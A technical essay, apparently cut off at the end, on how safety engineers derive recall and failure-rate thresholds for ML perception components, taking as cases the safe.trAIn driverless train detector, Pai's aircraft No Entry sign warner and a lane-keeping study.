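A developer who compares the system with a human driver doesn't have to argue about how many deaths are tolerable, because the public already accepts trains with drivers. The comparison does require knowing how well drivers perform. According to Meller and colleagues, the safe.trAIn partners had planned an explicit risk analysis but decided to compare the system with a driver instead. Meller and colleagues cite a 1993 dissertation by Hinzen, at RWTH Aachen University, on how human error affects railway safety, which puts the driver's error probability at 1%. They quote this as a single figure, without stating the distance, light or speed to which it applies.

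### The event trees and ATO-Risk

The project's safety experts also derived the 1% from event trees. An event tree starts with an event, such as a person stepping onto the track, and traces the possible outcomes, with a probability on each branch. If the experts know what accident rate is tolerable, they can calculate how often the detection function may fail.

Suppose a train meets one person on the track per year and half of the people the system misses do not get clear in time. If one collision in 200 years of operation is tolerable, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) can be 1%, because 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 collisions per year. If only one collision in 2,000 years is tolerable, the PFD has to be 0.1%. If three quarters of the people get clear instead of half, the PFD can be 2% with one collision in 200 years.

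These figures are invented. Meller and colleagues give the result of the real event trees but not the branch probabilities or the tolerable accident rate, so an outsider cannot check how much the result depends on any one assumption.

The 1% target was also supported by ATO-Risk, a study for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research that examined how often an AI-controlled train can fail and still be at least as safe as a train with a driver. Zeller describes the 1% as based on ATO-Risk "and further analysis", whereas Meller and colleagues write that ATO-Risk confirmed the level of safety the safe.trAIn project had found. The brief for ATO-Risk excluded safety targets for technical components, so the project partners must have set the limit for a perception system themselves.

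The three derivations of the 1% figure are probably not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Siemens Mobility led ATO-Risk, TÜV Rheinland took part in it, and both were partners in safe.trAIn. According to Tagiew and Balaji, the ATO-Risk report has a table of human error probabilities for various cases of obstacle detection, obtained by human reliability analysis. They say people in the field consider this theoretical method less realistic than accident records, field experiments or simulator studies.

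### Failures per demand and the integrity level

Safety engineers often limit failures per hour, which suits equipment that works all the time. A regional train, however, meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, according to Meller and colleagues. If a train runs for 5,000 hours a year and meets one obstacle in that time, a detector that misses every obstacle fails only once in 5,000 hours. That rate sounds tolerable even though the detector never works. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the share of obstacles it misses, is 100%. A detector with a PFD of 1% would miss two obstacles per million hours.

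Counting failures per demand has two drawbacks. First, the target doesn't account for the number of encounters, so a line with twice as many trespassers has twice as many collisions at the same PFD. This is fair in a comparison with a driver, who would face the same trespassers, but it means that 1% doesn't correspond to any particular number of deaths. Second, the PFD ignores false alarms. A detector that always reported an obstacle would have a PFD of zero, but the train could never run. The target therefore also needs a limit on false alarms.

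The project equates a 1% probability of failure on demand (PFD) with safety integrity level (SIL) 2. IEC 61508 requires a PFD below 1% for SIL 2, so exactly 1% strictly belongs to SIL 1. No practical test could tell 1% from 0.99%, but a team that needs SIL 2 and designs for exactly 1% has no margin.

A low PFD is not enough for a SIL, because the SIL also determines how rigorous development has to be. A detector that finds 99 of 100 people therefore meets only the numerical part of the target. Röhrig (2025) points out in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the TÜV Rheinland report on the project, that the railway software standard EN 50716 lists AI and machine learning as "not recommended" for all four SILs. A developer who uses them anyway has to justify the choice.

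### When PFD equals one minus recall

To make the target testable, the project set PFD equal to one minus recall, so a PFD of 1% requires a recall of 99%. Zeller adds that the team has to judge hits and misses against the definition of the safety function and calculate recall over a set of scenarios. The equation holds if each hit or miss is one encounter between the train and an obstacle, but not if it is one labelled person in one image, which is how developers usually calculate recall.

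Suppose that a test contains 100 encounters, each with one person and 100 images, and that the train can stop only if the system detects the person within the first 50 images. Three detectors each miss the person in 100 of the 10,000 images:

| Misses | Recall per image | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| One image in every encounter | 99% | 0% |
| All 100 images of one encounter | 99% | 1% |
| The first 50 images of two encounters | 99% | 2% |

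Recall per image is the same in all three rows, but the last detector detects two people too late for the train to stop. A team can't convert recall per image into a failure rate per encounter without knowing how the misses are distributed across encounters, and misses in successive images tend to occur together.

The result also depends on the mix of scenarios in the test. Suppose a detector misses 0.2% of people by day and 8.2% at night. If a tenth of the test encounters are at night, its PFD is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1%, which just meets the target. If half are at night, the PFD is 4.2%. The proportion should match the real line, but with less than one dangerous encounter per train per year, an operator needs records from a large fleet to estimate it.

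*RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set of people on and near railway tracks, with scenarios chosen to exclude suicidal intent. The exclusion is understandable because nobody expects a driver to prevent every suicide, but camera images don't show intent, and a person who has fallen asleep on the rails may look the same as one who wants to die there. Leaving such scenes out of a test would also leave out some of the people the system is supposed to protect.

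### How many encounters a test needs

If a detector misses 1% of people, it finds one person with probability 0.99 and n people in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, provided that the encounters are independent. To show with 95% confidence that the PFD is below 1%, the team needs enough encounters that a detector with a PFD of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of passing without a miss:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

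The team therefore needs 299 encounters without a single miss. If it allows one miss, it needs 473.

A test of 299 encounters is small by the standards of machine learning, but it is the minimum, and a good detector can easily fail it. A detector with a true PFD of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a miss. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A manufacturer who wants to pass on the first attempt has to build a detector much better than the target or run a longer test.

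The result from 299 encounters also applies only to the mix of scenarios in the test. If the team wants to show a PFD below 1% separately for ten conditions, such as fog, snow and darkness, it needs 2,990 encounters. One train that meets at most one dangerous obstacle a year would take at least 299 years to collect the first 299, and a fleet of 30 trains would take about ten, so the team has to stage or simulate the encounters. If it films the same two people on the same piece of track 299 times, the encounters are not independent and the calculation does not apply. If it simulates the encounters, it first has to show that the detector reacts to simulated people as it does to real ones.

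### Two detectors with a shared weakness

A single detector may never detect 99% of people, so the safe.trAIn design combines several different kinds. If two detectors each miss 10% of people and their misses are independent, both miss a person in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of encounters, which meets the target.

If one percentage point of each detector's 10% miss rate has a shared cause, such as heavy snowfall that blinds both the camera and the laser scanner, the pair misses about 1.8% of encounters, nearly twice the limit. Both fail because of snow in 1% of encounters, and their remaining misses, 9% each, coincide by chance in about 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81%. Improving either detector in clear weather cannot bring the pair below 1% while snow still causes that full point of shared misses. If the team halves the shared part to 0.5 points, the pair can meet the limit with each detector missing about another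 7% of encounters for separate reasons.

Testing the detectors separately would not reveal the problem. A team needs only 29 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that one detector misses fewer than 10%. It could test both this way, multiply the results and claim 1%, but that assumes the detectors' misses are independent. To support the claim with evidence, the team has to run both detectors on the same encounters, which again requires 299 encounters.

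### What measurements of drivers show

The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research commissioned simulator experiments, called ATO-Sense, to measure how well drivers see. Tagiew and Balaji describe the resulting data. Researchers at TU Berlin tested 18 qualified drivers, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested 25. The drivers followed simulated lines at 40, 100 or 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or near the track. The cubes were 90 or 180 centimetres wide and represented obstacles, including people. They appeared when the train was about 800 metres away. The drivers knew they did not have to brake.

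The experiments produced 711 measurements of reaction time and of the distance to the cube, but no miss rate. Meller and colleagues write that ATO-Sense measured how reliably people detect obstacles, but Tagiew and Balaji did not find the number of missed cubes in the project report or the cleaned data. They suggest deriving it from the raw data or running further experiments.

The published counts give a rough upper limit on how often drivers missed a cube. The Berlin routes had 17 cubes and the DLR routes 18. If every driver had completed every route, the cubes would have appeared 756 times, 45 more than the number of measurements. About 24 of the missing measurements look like lost runs. For instance, all eight cubes on one DLR route have 23 measurements each from 25 drivers. That leaves 21 possible misses in 732 appearances, or about 3%. Technical faults could account for all of them,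 so the true rate could be between zero and 3%, and the counts neither confirm nor refute the 1% figure.

Even an exact miss rate from these experiments would probably understate how often drivers miss obstacles in normal service. The drivers in the experiments knew that cubes would appear and met one about every four minutes, while a driver on a real regional line may go for more than a year without meeting a dangerous obstacle.

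Tagiew and Balaji also collect older measurements of how far away people notice objects. In German field experiments, drivers saw a person at a median distance of 240 metres and a person in a safety jacket at 400 metres. At night, both distances were less than 60 metres. In other German experiments, drivers saw a low-contrast, two-square-metre rectangle at 500 metres by day. Japanese accident records give a median of 60 metres for fallen trees and 30 metres for fallen rocks.

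These distances are short for a train. At 120 km/h, with a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, a train needs about 700 metres to stop. If the driver sees a person at 240 metres and brakes at once, the train is still travelling at about 97 km/h when it reaches the person. The 1% therefore cannot be the share of encounters in which drivers fail to prevent a collision. It might be the share of visible obstacles to which they fail to react, which is a much easier target to meet.

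Accident data also show how much the benchmark depends on what counts as a failure. Tagiew and Balaji cite a statistical analysis of accidents in an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. Drivers avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%, and about 12% in all conditions. If the project had used the 12% figure as its benchmark, a machine that failed to prevent 88% of collisions would have been as good as a driver. The figures come from one region, and some of the collisions may have been unavoidable.

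None of these measurements supports 1% as the rate at which drivers fail to detect obstacles, and the accident data would support a far higher rate of failing to avoid them. A 1% target may still be sensible for a machine, since it is stricter than the accident data would justify and the public may expect more of a driverless train than of a driver. But the target would then be based on a judgement about what people will accept, not on measured driver performance.

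The project's requirements already go beyond the driver in detection range. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, a report by one of the project's assessors, gives the required range as 600 metres, more than twice the median distance at which drivers saw a person without a safety jacket. The prototype did not reach this range. Whether a detector meets the 1% target depends heavily on the range required. If it first detects a person at 300 metres, that counts as a miss under a 600-metre requirement but as a success if it only has to match a driver.

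### What else a driver does

A driver's error rate also leaves out much of what the driver contributes. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight current and former British railway workers, including drivers, route designers and union safety staff. The interviewees said drivers have to know the signals, level crossings and station entry speeds kilometres before they reach them. Learning a new route takes weeks or months in the cab and an exam, and a first route typically takes 13 to 18 months. Drivers also rely on signallers, who tell them how to react to hazards beyond their view, and on guards, who deal with fires and can have the train stopped.

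A detector with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1% may not be an adequate replacement for a driver with an error rate of 1%. A driver who knows that children often cross behind a certain bridge can slow down before anyone is visible. A detector that only processes images cannot do this, even if it recognises visible people equally well. The driver's record also depends on colleagues, rules and maintenance. One interviewee, a retired driver, said that "the line itself is safe" and that the driver just has to avoid mistakes.

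Tagiew and Balaji have a partial answer. The regulation lets a developer use a reference system for one, several or all hazards, so the detector can match the driver at detecting obstacles while other equipment takes over the driver's other tasks. They also want a list of the driver's functions and how the technical system performs each one. This works for tasks on the list. Route knowledge is harder to separate, because it affects how well a driver detects obstacles.

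The interviews are limited evidence. Hunter and colleagues recruited participants through the train drivers' union ASLEF, whose members have an interest in keeping human drivers, and asked for opinions and experiences instead of measuring performance. One participant, a safety officer, pointed out that people who cannot take the train go by car instead, which adds to the overall risk. A detector that meets the 1% target by stopping the train for every plastic bag could therefore make travel more dangerous.

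Hunter and colleagues also cite a study of British passenger trains which found that drivers pass signals at danger at a rate of 1 in 43,000, about 430 times lower than 1%. The two rates are compatible because drivers know where to expect signals but do not expect a person on the track. The difference shows that a driver's error rate depends on the task, so a developer could not apply a single rate to every task.

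### The European position and the missing thresholds

European railways have not settled on a common target for the whole function. Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, analysed the automatic driving functions that the European research programme Europe's Rail is developing. They set a tolerable failure rate for each function based on the severity of the possible accident, then relax it where an independent barrier, such as automatic train protection, reduces the risk. They apply this method to the modules that drive the train and decide how to react, and leave perception to a separate analysis.

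Because of this division, somebody has to decide whether the 1% covers both detection and reaction. Foreste and colleagues acknowledge that the two cannot easily be separated, since a safety function may need both. If detection fails on 1% of demands and reaction fails on another 0.5%, the train does not respond on about 1.5% of them. Foreste and colleagues write that the separate analyses still have to be harmonised, that this was outside their task, and that they did not know whether anyone had planned it.

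Trials are going ahead in the meantime. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes one in which a train without passengers ran in ordinary mixed traffic between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands, using stereo cameras and laser scanners to detect signals and obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji hope the ATO-Sense data will help turn DIN SPEC 91516, a German specification on human performance, into a full standard with targets based on human drivers.

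A target for the whole function would not set the component thresholds, though some of them could in principle be derived from the 1%. Suppose that 5% of dangerous encounters happen in fog and that the system misses 0.8% of people in all other conditions. To keep the total at 1%, it may miss up to (1% − 0.95 × 0.8%) / 0.05 = 4.8% of people in fog. This would give a threshold for robustness in fog, but nobody knows what share of dangerous encounters actually happen in fog.

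But the result is a miss rate per encounter for the complete system, whereas the robustness requirement for the track detector is a minimum overlap between its output and the true track. To derive one from the other, the team would have to know how often a given loss of overlap makes the whole system miss a person. The requirements on labels and synthetic data are even less directly related to a miss rate per encounter. TÜV NORD concluded that the project still had to prove more thoroughly that its safety measures are as effective as it claimed. No published safe.trAIn report derives the thresholds for label accuracy, synthetic data or robustness from the 1% target.

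## An aircraft sign detector: from a failure probability per flight to a recall of 0.9

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a recall threshold for a neural network from a limit on failures of the whole system, which is the calculation that safe.trAIn lacked. The system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a No Entry sign, and the network's recall must be at least 0.9. Readers can repeat every step, so they can distinguish the calculated numbers from the chosen ones.

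### The warning system

No Entry signs at an airport mark areas that an aircraft must not enter, such as a taxiway reserved for traffic in the other direction or a road that crosses the taxiway. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and pre-processing software turns the video into a series of images. For each image, a neural network reports whether it detects a No Entry sign. Post-processing software then uses 12 successive reports to determine whether to confirm the sign. If it does, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. Pai treats the pre-processing, the network and the post-processing as one ML component. The controller can also brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

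The number 12 depends on how much time the system has. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and detection has to begin 85 metres from the sign. A pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 46 metres in that time, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, so the network has to process about ten images per second.

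### From a minor failure to 2 in 10,000

A quantitative safety objective is the upper limit that an aviation safety assessment sets on the average probability of a harmful event. The limit is lower for more severe effects. A missing or false alert counts as a "minor" failure, a class for slight reductions in safety margins and slight increases in the crew's workload. The limit for this class is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

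The class is this mild because pilots look out for the signs themselves, and the system only helps if they are distracted. If the aircraft relied on the system to stop, the failure would belong to a more severe class and all the numbers below would change.

Pai divides the limit with a fault tree. The alert malfunctions if the cockpit warning system malfunctions, if the controller malfunctions or if other hardware fails at random, and the controller malfunctions if the ML component gives it a wrong answer. Any one of these causes is enough, so they have to share the limit:

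- Over an average flight of four hours, 1 in 1,000 per hour amounts to 4 in 1,000 per flight.
- The ML component gets a tenth of this, or 4 in 10,000 per flight.
- The aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each sign.

Pai states the last figure per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft meets one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in.

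Pai takes these budgets from an earlier assessment of the system and confirms that they add up, but doesn't explain why the ML component should get a tenth. A designer with very reliable hardware could give the ML component more. The limit also depends on the length of the flight. If an aircraft met two signs on every one-hour flight and the budget shrank in proportion, the limit would be 0.5 in 10,000 per sign.

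The limit of 2 in 10,000 is 50 times stricter than the 1% safe.trAIn chose for its trains, even though a missing alert is only a minor failure. A limit per flight hour has to cover every sign the aircraft meets in that hour, while the train's limit does not depend on the number of obstacles.

Putting an ML component into this fault tree departs from normal practice. Aviation engineers give failure probabilities to hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. They give software a development assurance level instead, which sets how rigorously they must develop and check it, with level A for the most critical functions. A software error has no failure rate of its own, because the same input always produces the same wrong output.

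A trained network that no longer learns also gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. Pai argues that it nevertheless has a failure probability, because some images are more common than others. If the network will give wrong answers for 10% of the images it receives, its failure probability is 10%. The definition is sound, but it makes the probability depend on the airports as well as the network, so the same network has a different failure probability at an airport with more fog.

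### Six detections in twelve images

The post-processing confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses a sign in any one image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

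Here i is the number of missed images, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For example, C(12, 7) is 792.

Pai solves the formula with a graph of the failure probability for different values of p. At p = 0.124 the failure probability is 2 in 10,000, so a detector that misses 12.4% of images just meets the objective. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which leaves a margin. At that rate:

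- Exactly 7 misses: 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 0.0000468
- Exactly 8 misses: 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ = 0.0000032
- 9 or more misses: 0.0000002

The total is 0.0000502, or about 5 in 100,000, which is a quarter of the limit. A miss rate of at most 0.1 means a recall of at least 0.9.

This is recall per image, and Pai's formula converts it into a failure rate per sign by assuming that the misses are independent.

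The rule of 6 in 12 affects the threshold far more than the safety objective does. The same formula, with the same limit of 2 in 10,000, gives these results for other rules:

| Detections needed to confirm a sign | Highest miss rate per image | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 5 of 12 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.124 | 0.876 |
| 7 of 12 | 0.083 | 0.92 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.000017 | 0.99998 |

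Pai considers the rules from 5 to 7 of 12, reading slightly more generous limits off the graph, and picks 6 as an example. The calculation also allows a 1-of-12 rule, which would let the network miss almost half the images, but false alarms are the reason to avoid it. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 1% of images where there is none. With independent errors, it would raise a false alarm in 11% of sets of 12 such images under the 1-of-12 rule, but in fewer than one in a billion under the 6-of-12 rule. Pai does not calculate false alarms, so the choice of 6 is a judgement.

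The lowest acceptable recall depends surprisingly little on the objective. A failure needs at least seven misses, so its probability changes roughly with the seventh power of the miss rate. If the objective were ten times stricter, the lowest acceptable recall would rise from 0.876 to 0.913, and if it were 100 times stricter, to 0.94. This helps a team that is unsure how strict its objective should be. But the result holds only if the misses are independent, and it's hard to believe that six more points of recall would make a warning system 100 times more dependable.

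Pai also limits the share of missed images in each set of 12 to 0.187, which is the sum of the expected number of misses (1.2) and one standard deviation (1.04), divided by 12. A set with three misses exceeds this limit. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 meets the recall requirement but would miss three or more images in 11% of sets, even with independent errors. The two requirements are compatible only if the team averages the share over many sets.

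### An earlier answer of 0.81

Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, had assessed the system a year earlier in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). They meant their case study to help the aviation industry agree on how to certify ML. According to Pai, they allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image (a recall of at least 0.81), and the system confirmed a sign after detecting it in 5 of 12 images.

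Pai makes two main criticisms. One is that the original analysis treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai counts it as a malfunction instead, because an alert can be missing even while all the equipment is running. This changes the logic of the fault tree but not the numbers, because both failures are minor and have the same limit.

The other criticism is that they gave little justification for using the Poisson distribution, though they acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each has a small chance of failure, so it is a poor fit for twelve images with a miss rate of 0.19. With their values, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4 in 10,000 per sign, twice the limit.

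Pai is right about the distribution, but changing it explains only a small part of the difference between 0.81 and 0.9. Using the binomial formula with the old rule of 5 in 12 raises the required recall from 0.81 to 0.83. Changing the rule to 6 in 12 raises it to 0.876, and Pai's margin raises it to 0.9. The rule and the margin, which account for about seven of the nine percentage points, are design choices that another engineer could reasonably make differently.

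Pai finds that other fields lack this derivation too. Studies of pedestrian detection for cars give metrics and target values but little explanation of how the values follow from safety objectives, and the survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins does not address the derivation specifically. Methods for estimating the reliability of neural networks usually start from a trained model and its data, whereas Pai starts from the safety of the system.

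### A test set of 26,393 independent samples

A detector that misses 10% of the test images may miss more in service, because the test images are only a sample. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to work out how large the sample has to be. For n independent test images, it limits the probability that the true and the measured miss rates differ by more than a tolerance ε:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

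If the team wants this probability to be at most δ, it needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The highest acceptable miss rate is 0.124 and the required one is 0.1, so the measured rate may be wrong by up to 0.024 before the detector breaks the objective. Pai multiplies this by a safety factor of 0.5 to get a tolerance of 0.012, and sets δ, the accepted risk that the test misleads the team by more than that, to 0.001. The result is

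n ≥ ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.6009 / 0.000288 = 26,392.02

so the team needs 26,393 samples. If the detector misses exactly 10% of them, the team can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is no higher than 11.2%.

Most of this number comes from the choice of safety factor and confidence level. Without the safety factor, 6,599 samples would be enough. With the factor but at the more common confidence of 95%, the team would need 12,809, and with both changes only 3,203. Pai chooses δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the two probabilities measure different things. δ is the chance that a test set is misleading, while the safety objective concerns the chance of a failed alert in an hour of flight, and neither can be calculated from the other.

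A stricter requirement also reduces the number of samples needed for testing. If the team required a recall of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the tolerance would grow to 0.037 and the test would need 2,777 samples. A manufacturer with a good detector therefore has a reason to set a higher threshold than the objective requires.

Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, so it requires more samples than most cases need. Pai notes that a normal approximation to the binomial could require fewer, if its assumptions hold. For the same tolerance and confidence, the approximation would require about 6,800 samples.

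Pai suggests using the same procedure to decide how much training data is needed. The formula is valid for test images but not for training images, because the developers have fitted the model to the training images. A large enough network can memorise its training images and score perfectly on them, even if it does badly on other images.

### When the network misses the same sign repeatedly

The network receives all 12 images within 1.2 seconds, and the aircraft moves only 1.5 metres between images. If low sun, dirt or a parked vehicle hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. The network also tends to give similar images similar answers, which makes repeated errors more likely.

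In the extreme case, the misses are perfectly correlated, so the network either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. With a recall of 0.9, it misses one sign in ten completely, so the failure probability is 0.1, which is 500 times the objective. To meet the objective, the network would need a recall of 0.9998.

Much weaker correlation is enough to break the limit. Suppose the network misses 5% of images by day and 25% at night, and the aircraft encounters a quarter of all signs at night. The overall miss rate is 10%, as required. Even if the misses are independent on any given approach, the system fails to confirm 1.4% of the signs at night and 0.36% of all signs, which is 18 times the limit. If the misses are instead independent except for a few signs that the network never detects, the system stays within the limit only if there are at most about 1.5 such signs in 10,000.

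Correlation can also help the system. The sign looks almost 30% larger in the last image than in the first, because the aircraft is closer. A network that missed each sign in the first six images and found it in the last six would have a recall of only 0.5, but the system would confirm every sign. A recall of 0.9 is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the team assumes independence only to write the requirements and must not rely on it to show that the detector meets them. The team must check every requirement, including the original limit of 2 in 10,000 per sign, on realistic, correlated image sequences. A detector with perfectly correlated misses would fail this check even if it passed the recall test.

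This is a good answer, but it makes recall a preliminary check and the test of whole approaches to signs the real evidence. Pai goes further and argues that the derived requirements describe the worst tolerable case. The reasoning is that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so since the requirements meet the objective for random behaviour, any network that satisfies them will meet it too. This is true by definition if the requirements include the limit per sign, but it isn't true of the recall requirement alone, to which the perfectly correlated detector is a counterexample.

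Testing the limit per sign directly takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, by the same calculation that gave 299 encounters for the train. The recall test could take more approaches than that, because its 26,393 samples must be independent. Twelve images of one approach may be worth little more than one sample, so the team would need up to 26,393 separate approaches. With that many recordings, the team could test the objective directly, without assuming anything about successive images.

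Aircraft can collect 15,000 approaches to signs much more easily than trains can collect 299 dangerous encounters, because signs are common. Ten aircraft that each make three flights a day and meet two signs per flight would record that many approaches in about eight months, without anyone having to act on the alerts. But the recordings would show the same signs at the same airports repeatedly, and in most of them the pilot would be about to turn away from the sign rather than drive past it.

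Pai sets further conditions for the method. The camera has to work and stay calibrated, the data must arrive uncorrupted and in order, and the pre-processing must not add anything misleading to the images. The team has to define the operational design domain (ODD) carefully and make sure the component receives only the kinds of images it was designed for. The mix of images has to stay stable over the period the failure probability applies to.

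The example is deliberately cautious in using a single chain of components with no backup, so a failure anywhere in the chain disables the system. Pai points out that the limits for each part are therefore stricter than they would be in a system with redundancy. That is a reasonable starting point, but even with stricter limits, the calculation still depends on misses being independent. Pai describes the method as an initial one and leaves its full validation to future research.

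### False alarms, other signs and labels

The derivation covers only situations where a No Entry sign is present and assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one. A detector that took every airport sign for a No Entry sign would have perfect recall and meet all the derived requirements, but pilots would soon ignore it. The safety assessment counts a false alarm as a malfunction, so false alarms should use up part of the ML component's budget. If they took half of it, the highest acceptable miss rate would fall from 0.124 to 0.111. The required miss rate of at most 0.1 would still be strict enough, but the team would also need a limit on false alarms. Pai concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without such a limit and plans to extend the model.

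*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a related system that recognises several types of airport sign, including holding position signs, which an aircraft may not pass without the controller's approval. One version informs the pilot, another can trigger automatic braking, and a version that feeds an autonomous aircraft's control system could need assurance level B or A. A team would have to repeat the calculation for each type of sign and each use, because the severity of a miss and the number of signs per flight differ.

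The recall requirement is also incomplete as a test. Pai counts a detection as correct only if the network draws the right box around the sign, but doesn't set an IoU cut-off, the minimum overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The measured recall therefore depends on the cut-off chosen, even though that choice doesn't affect the alert the pilot hears.

AI safety concerns such as inaccurate labels affect the calculation only through recall. The margin between a miss rate of 0.1 and the maximum of 0.124 can provide a threshold for labelling errors in the test images. If the labellers overlook some small or dirty signs and the network misses all of them too, the test does not count these misses, and the measured recall is too high. With 3% of the signs unlabelled, a measured recall of 0.9 corresponds to a true recall of 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873, which is below the minimum of 0.876. Pai's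 tolerance for sampling error takes up half of the margin, and the other half could cover unlabelled signs up to about 1.3% of the total.

Pai does not make this calculation, but it lets a team derive a limit on labelling errors from a safety objective, which safe.trAIn could not do. It still assumes that misses are independent, and it works only for missing labels in the test data, not for errors in the training labels.

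Pai leaves robustness for later but suggests how to include it. The team could divide the total miss rate of 0.124 into one part for abnormal images, such as those taken with a dirty lens, and another for ordinary errors. If abnormal images made up 5% of the total and the team allotted them 0.02 of the 0.124, the network could miss up to 40% of them. This would give a number for the robustness threshold, which the train project left as a symbol. But the team would have to know how often abnormal images occur and accept such a high miss rate on them. Those misses would also tend to occur in the same approach, and the 6-of-12 rule protects least against misses that cluster.

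### Aviation guidance in 2025 and 2026

Pai wrote that the available guidance, including EASA's 2024 concept paper, did not explain how to derive a performance requirement from a safety objective. He still expected regulators to require this derivation. Parts of his work have informed the committees drafting ED-324, the standard for ML in aircraft.

A presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), treats ML somewhat differently from Pai. It describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, and attributes random failure only to the hardware. It also calls safety in ML "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two views are compatible if a calculation like Pai's sets the threshold and the finished model then either meets it or fails. The first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324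 will not apply to functions above assurance level C, so it would exclude the autonomous version of the sign classifier.

EASA's rules are at an earlier stage. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period for EASA's first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

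Other researchers are trying to extend the calculation to networks that output a number instead of a yes or no. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, Dalla Corte (2026) examines a system that helps a helicopter line up with a runway. He proposes measuring the exceedance rate, which is how often the output goes beyond an acceptable limit, and sets requirements for overall performance, local performance and operational tolerance. He lists a failure probability per flight hour, Pai's starting point, as future work.

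## Lane keeping: where calculation ends and judgement begins

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) make a similar calculation for a car, using four levels of requirements. They start from the chance that the car leaves its lane and end with thresholds for the ML model that finds the lane markings: an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, including true negatives, where the model correctly reports nothing. Each requirement is traceable, meaning it has a recorded link to the requirement it comes from and a reason for that link.

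### From the lane to the image

The car has automated lane centring, which keeps it in the middle of its lane on a US highway. A camera films the road, the ML model finds the lane markings, a tracker works out how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 metres per second (112 km/h). The requirements at each level are:

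- **Vehicle:** The car must stay within its safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) per hour.
- **Perception:** The error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the markings disappear, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for up to 0.94 seconds.
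- **ML component:** Four requirements cover the position error, false detections, missed markings and long runs of images without a detection.
- **ML model:** The model must meet the limits on accuracy, recall and precision, plus one on how precisely it locates the markings.

Nobody can test the vehicle requirement on the road, because one car would have to drive for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. The evidence therefore has to come from the lower levels, so the steps between them matter.

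The 0.66 metres depends on the lane width, the size of the car and the curvature of the road. A car in the middle of a straight lane has 0.95 metres on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. Shahbeigi and colleagues do not show how they calculated the 0.94 seconds, but it can be reconstructed as the time a car needs to move 0.66 metres sideways if it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for half of the time and slows down at the same rate for the other half: 2 × √(0.66/3) = 0.94. The component requirement expresses this as 94 images, which implies a camera that takes 100 images per second. At that rate, the 143 images last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. The paper does not show how the 143 was derived.

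The case study gives perception 47% of the vehicle's failure budget. It takes failure data from *Components and Their Failure Rates in Autonomous Driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023) but does not show how the data lead to this share. Another designer could divide the budget differently, just as another designer could choose a share other than Pai's tenth for the sign detector.

The chain also covers only one safety goal, staying in the lane. The US road safety agency NHTSA identified five vehicle-level goals in its hazard analysis of a generic lane centring system, and a complete set of requirements would need a chain for each.

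### A template that allows for errors

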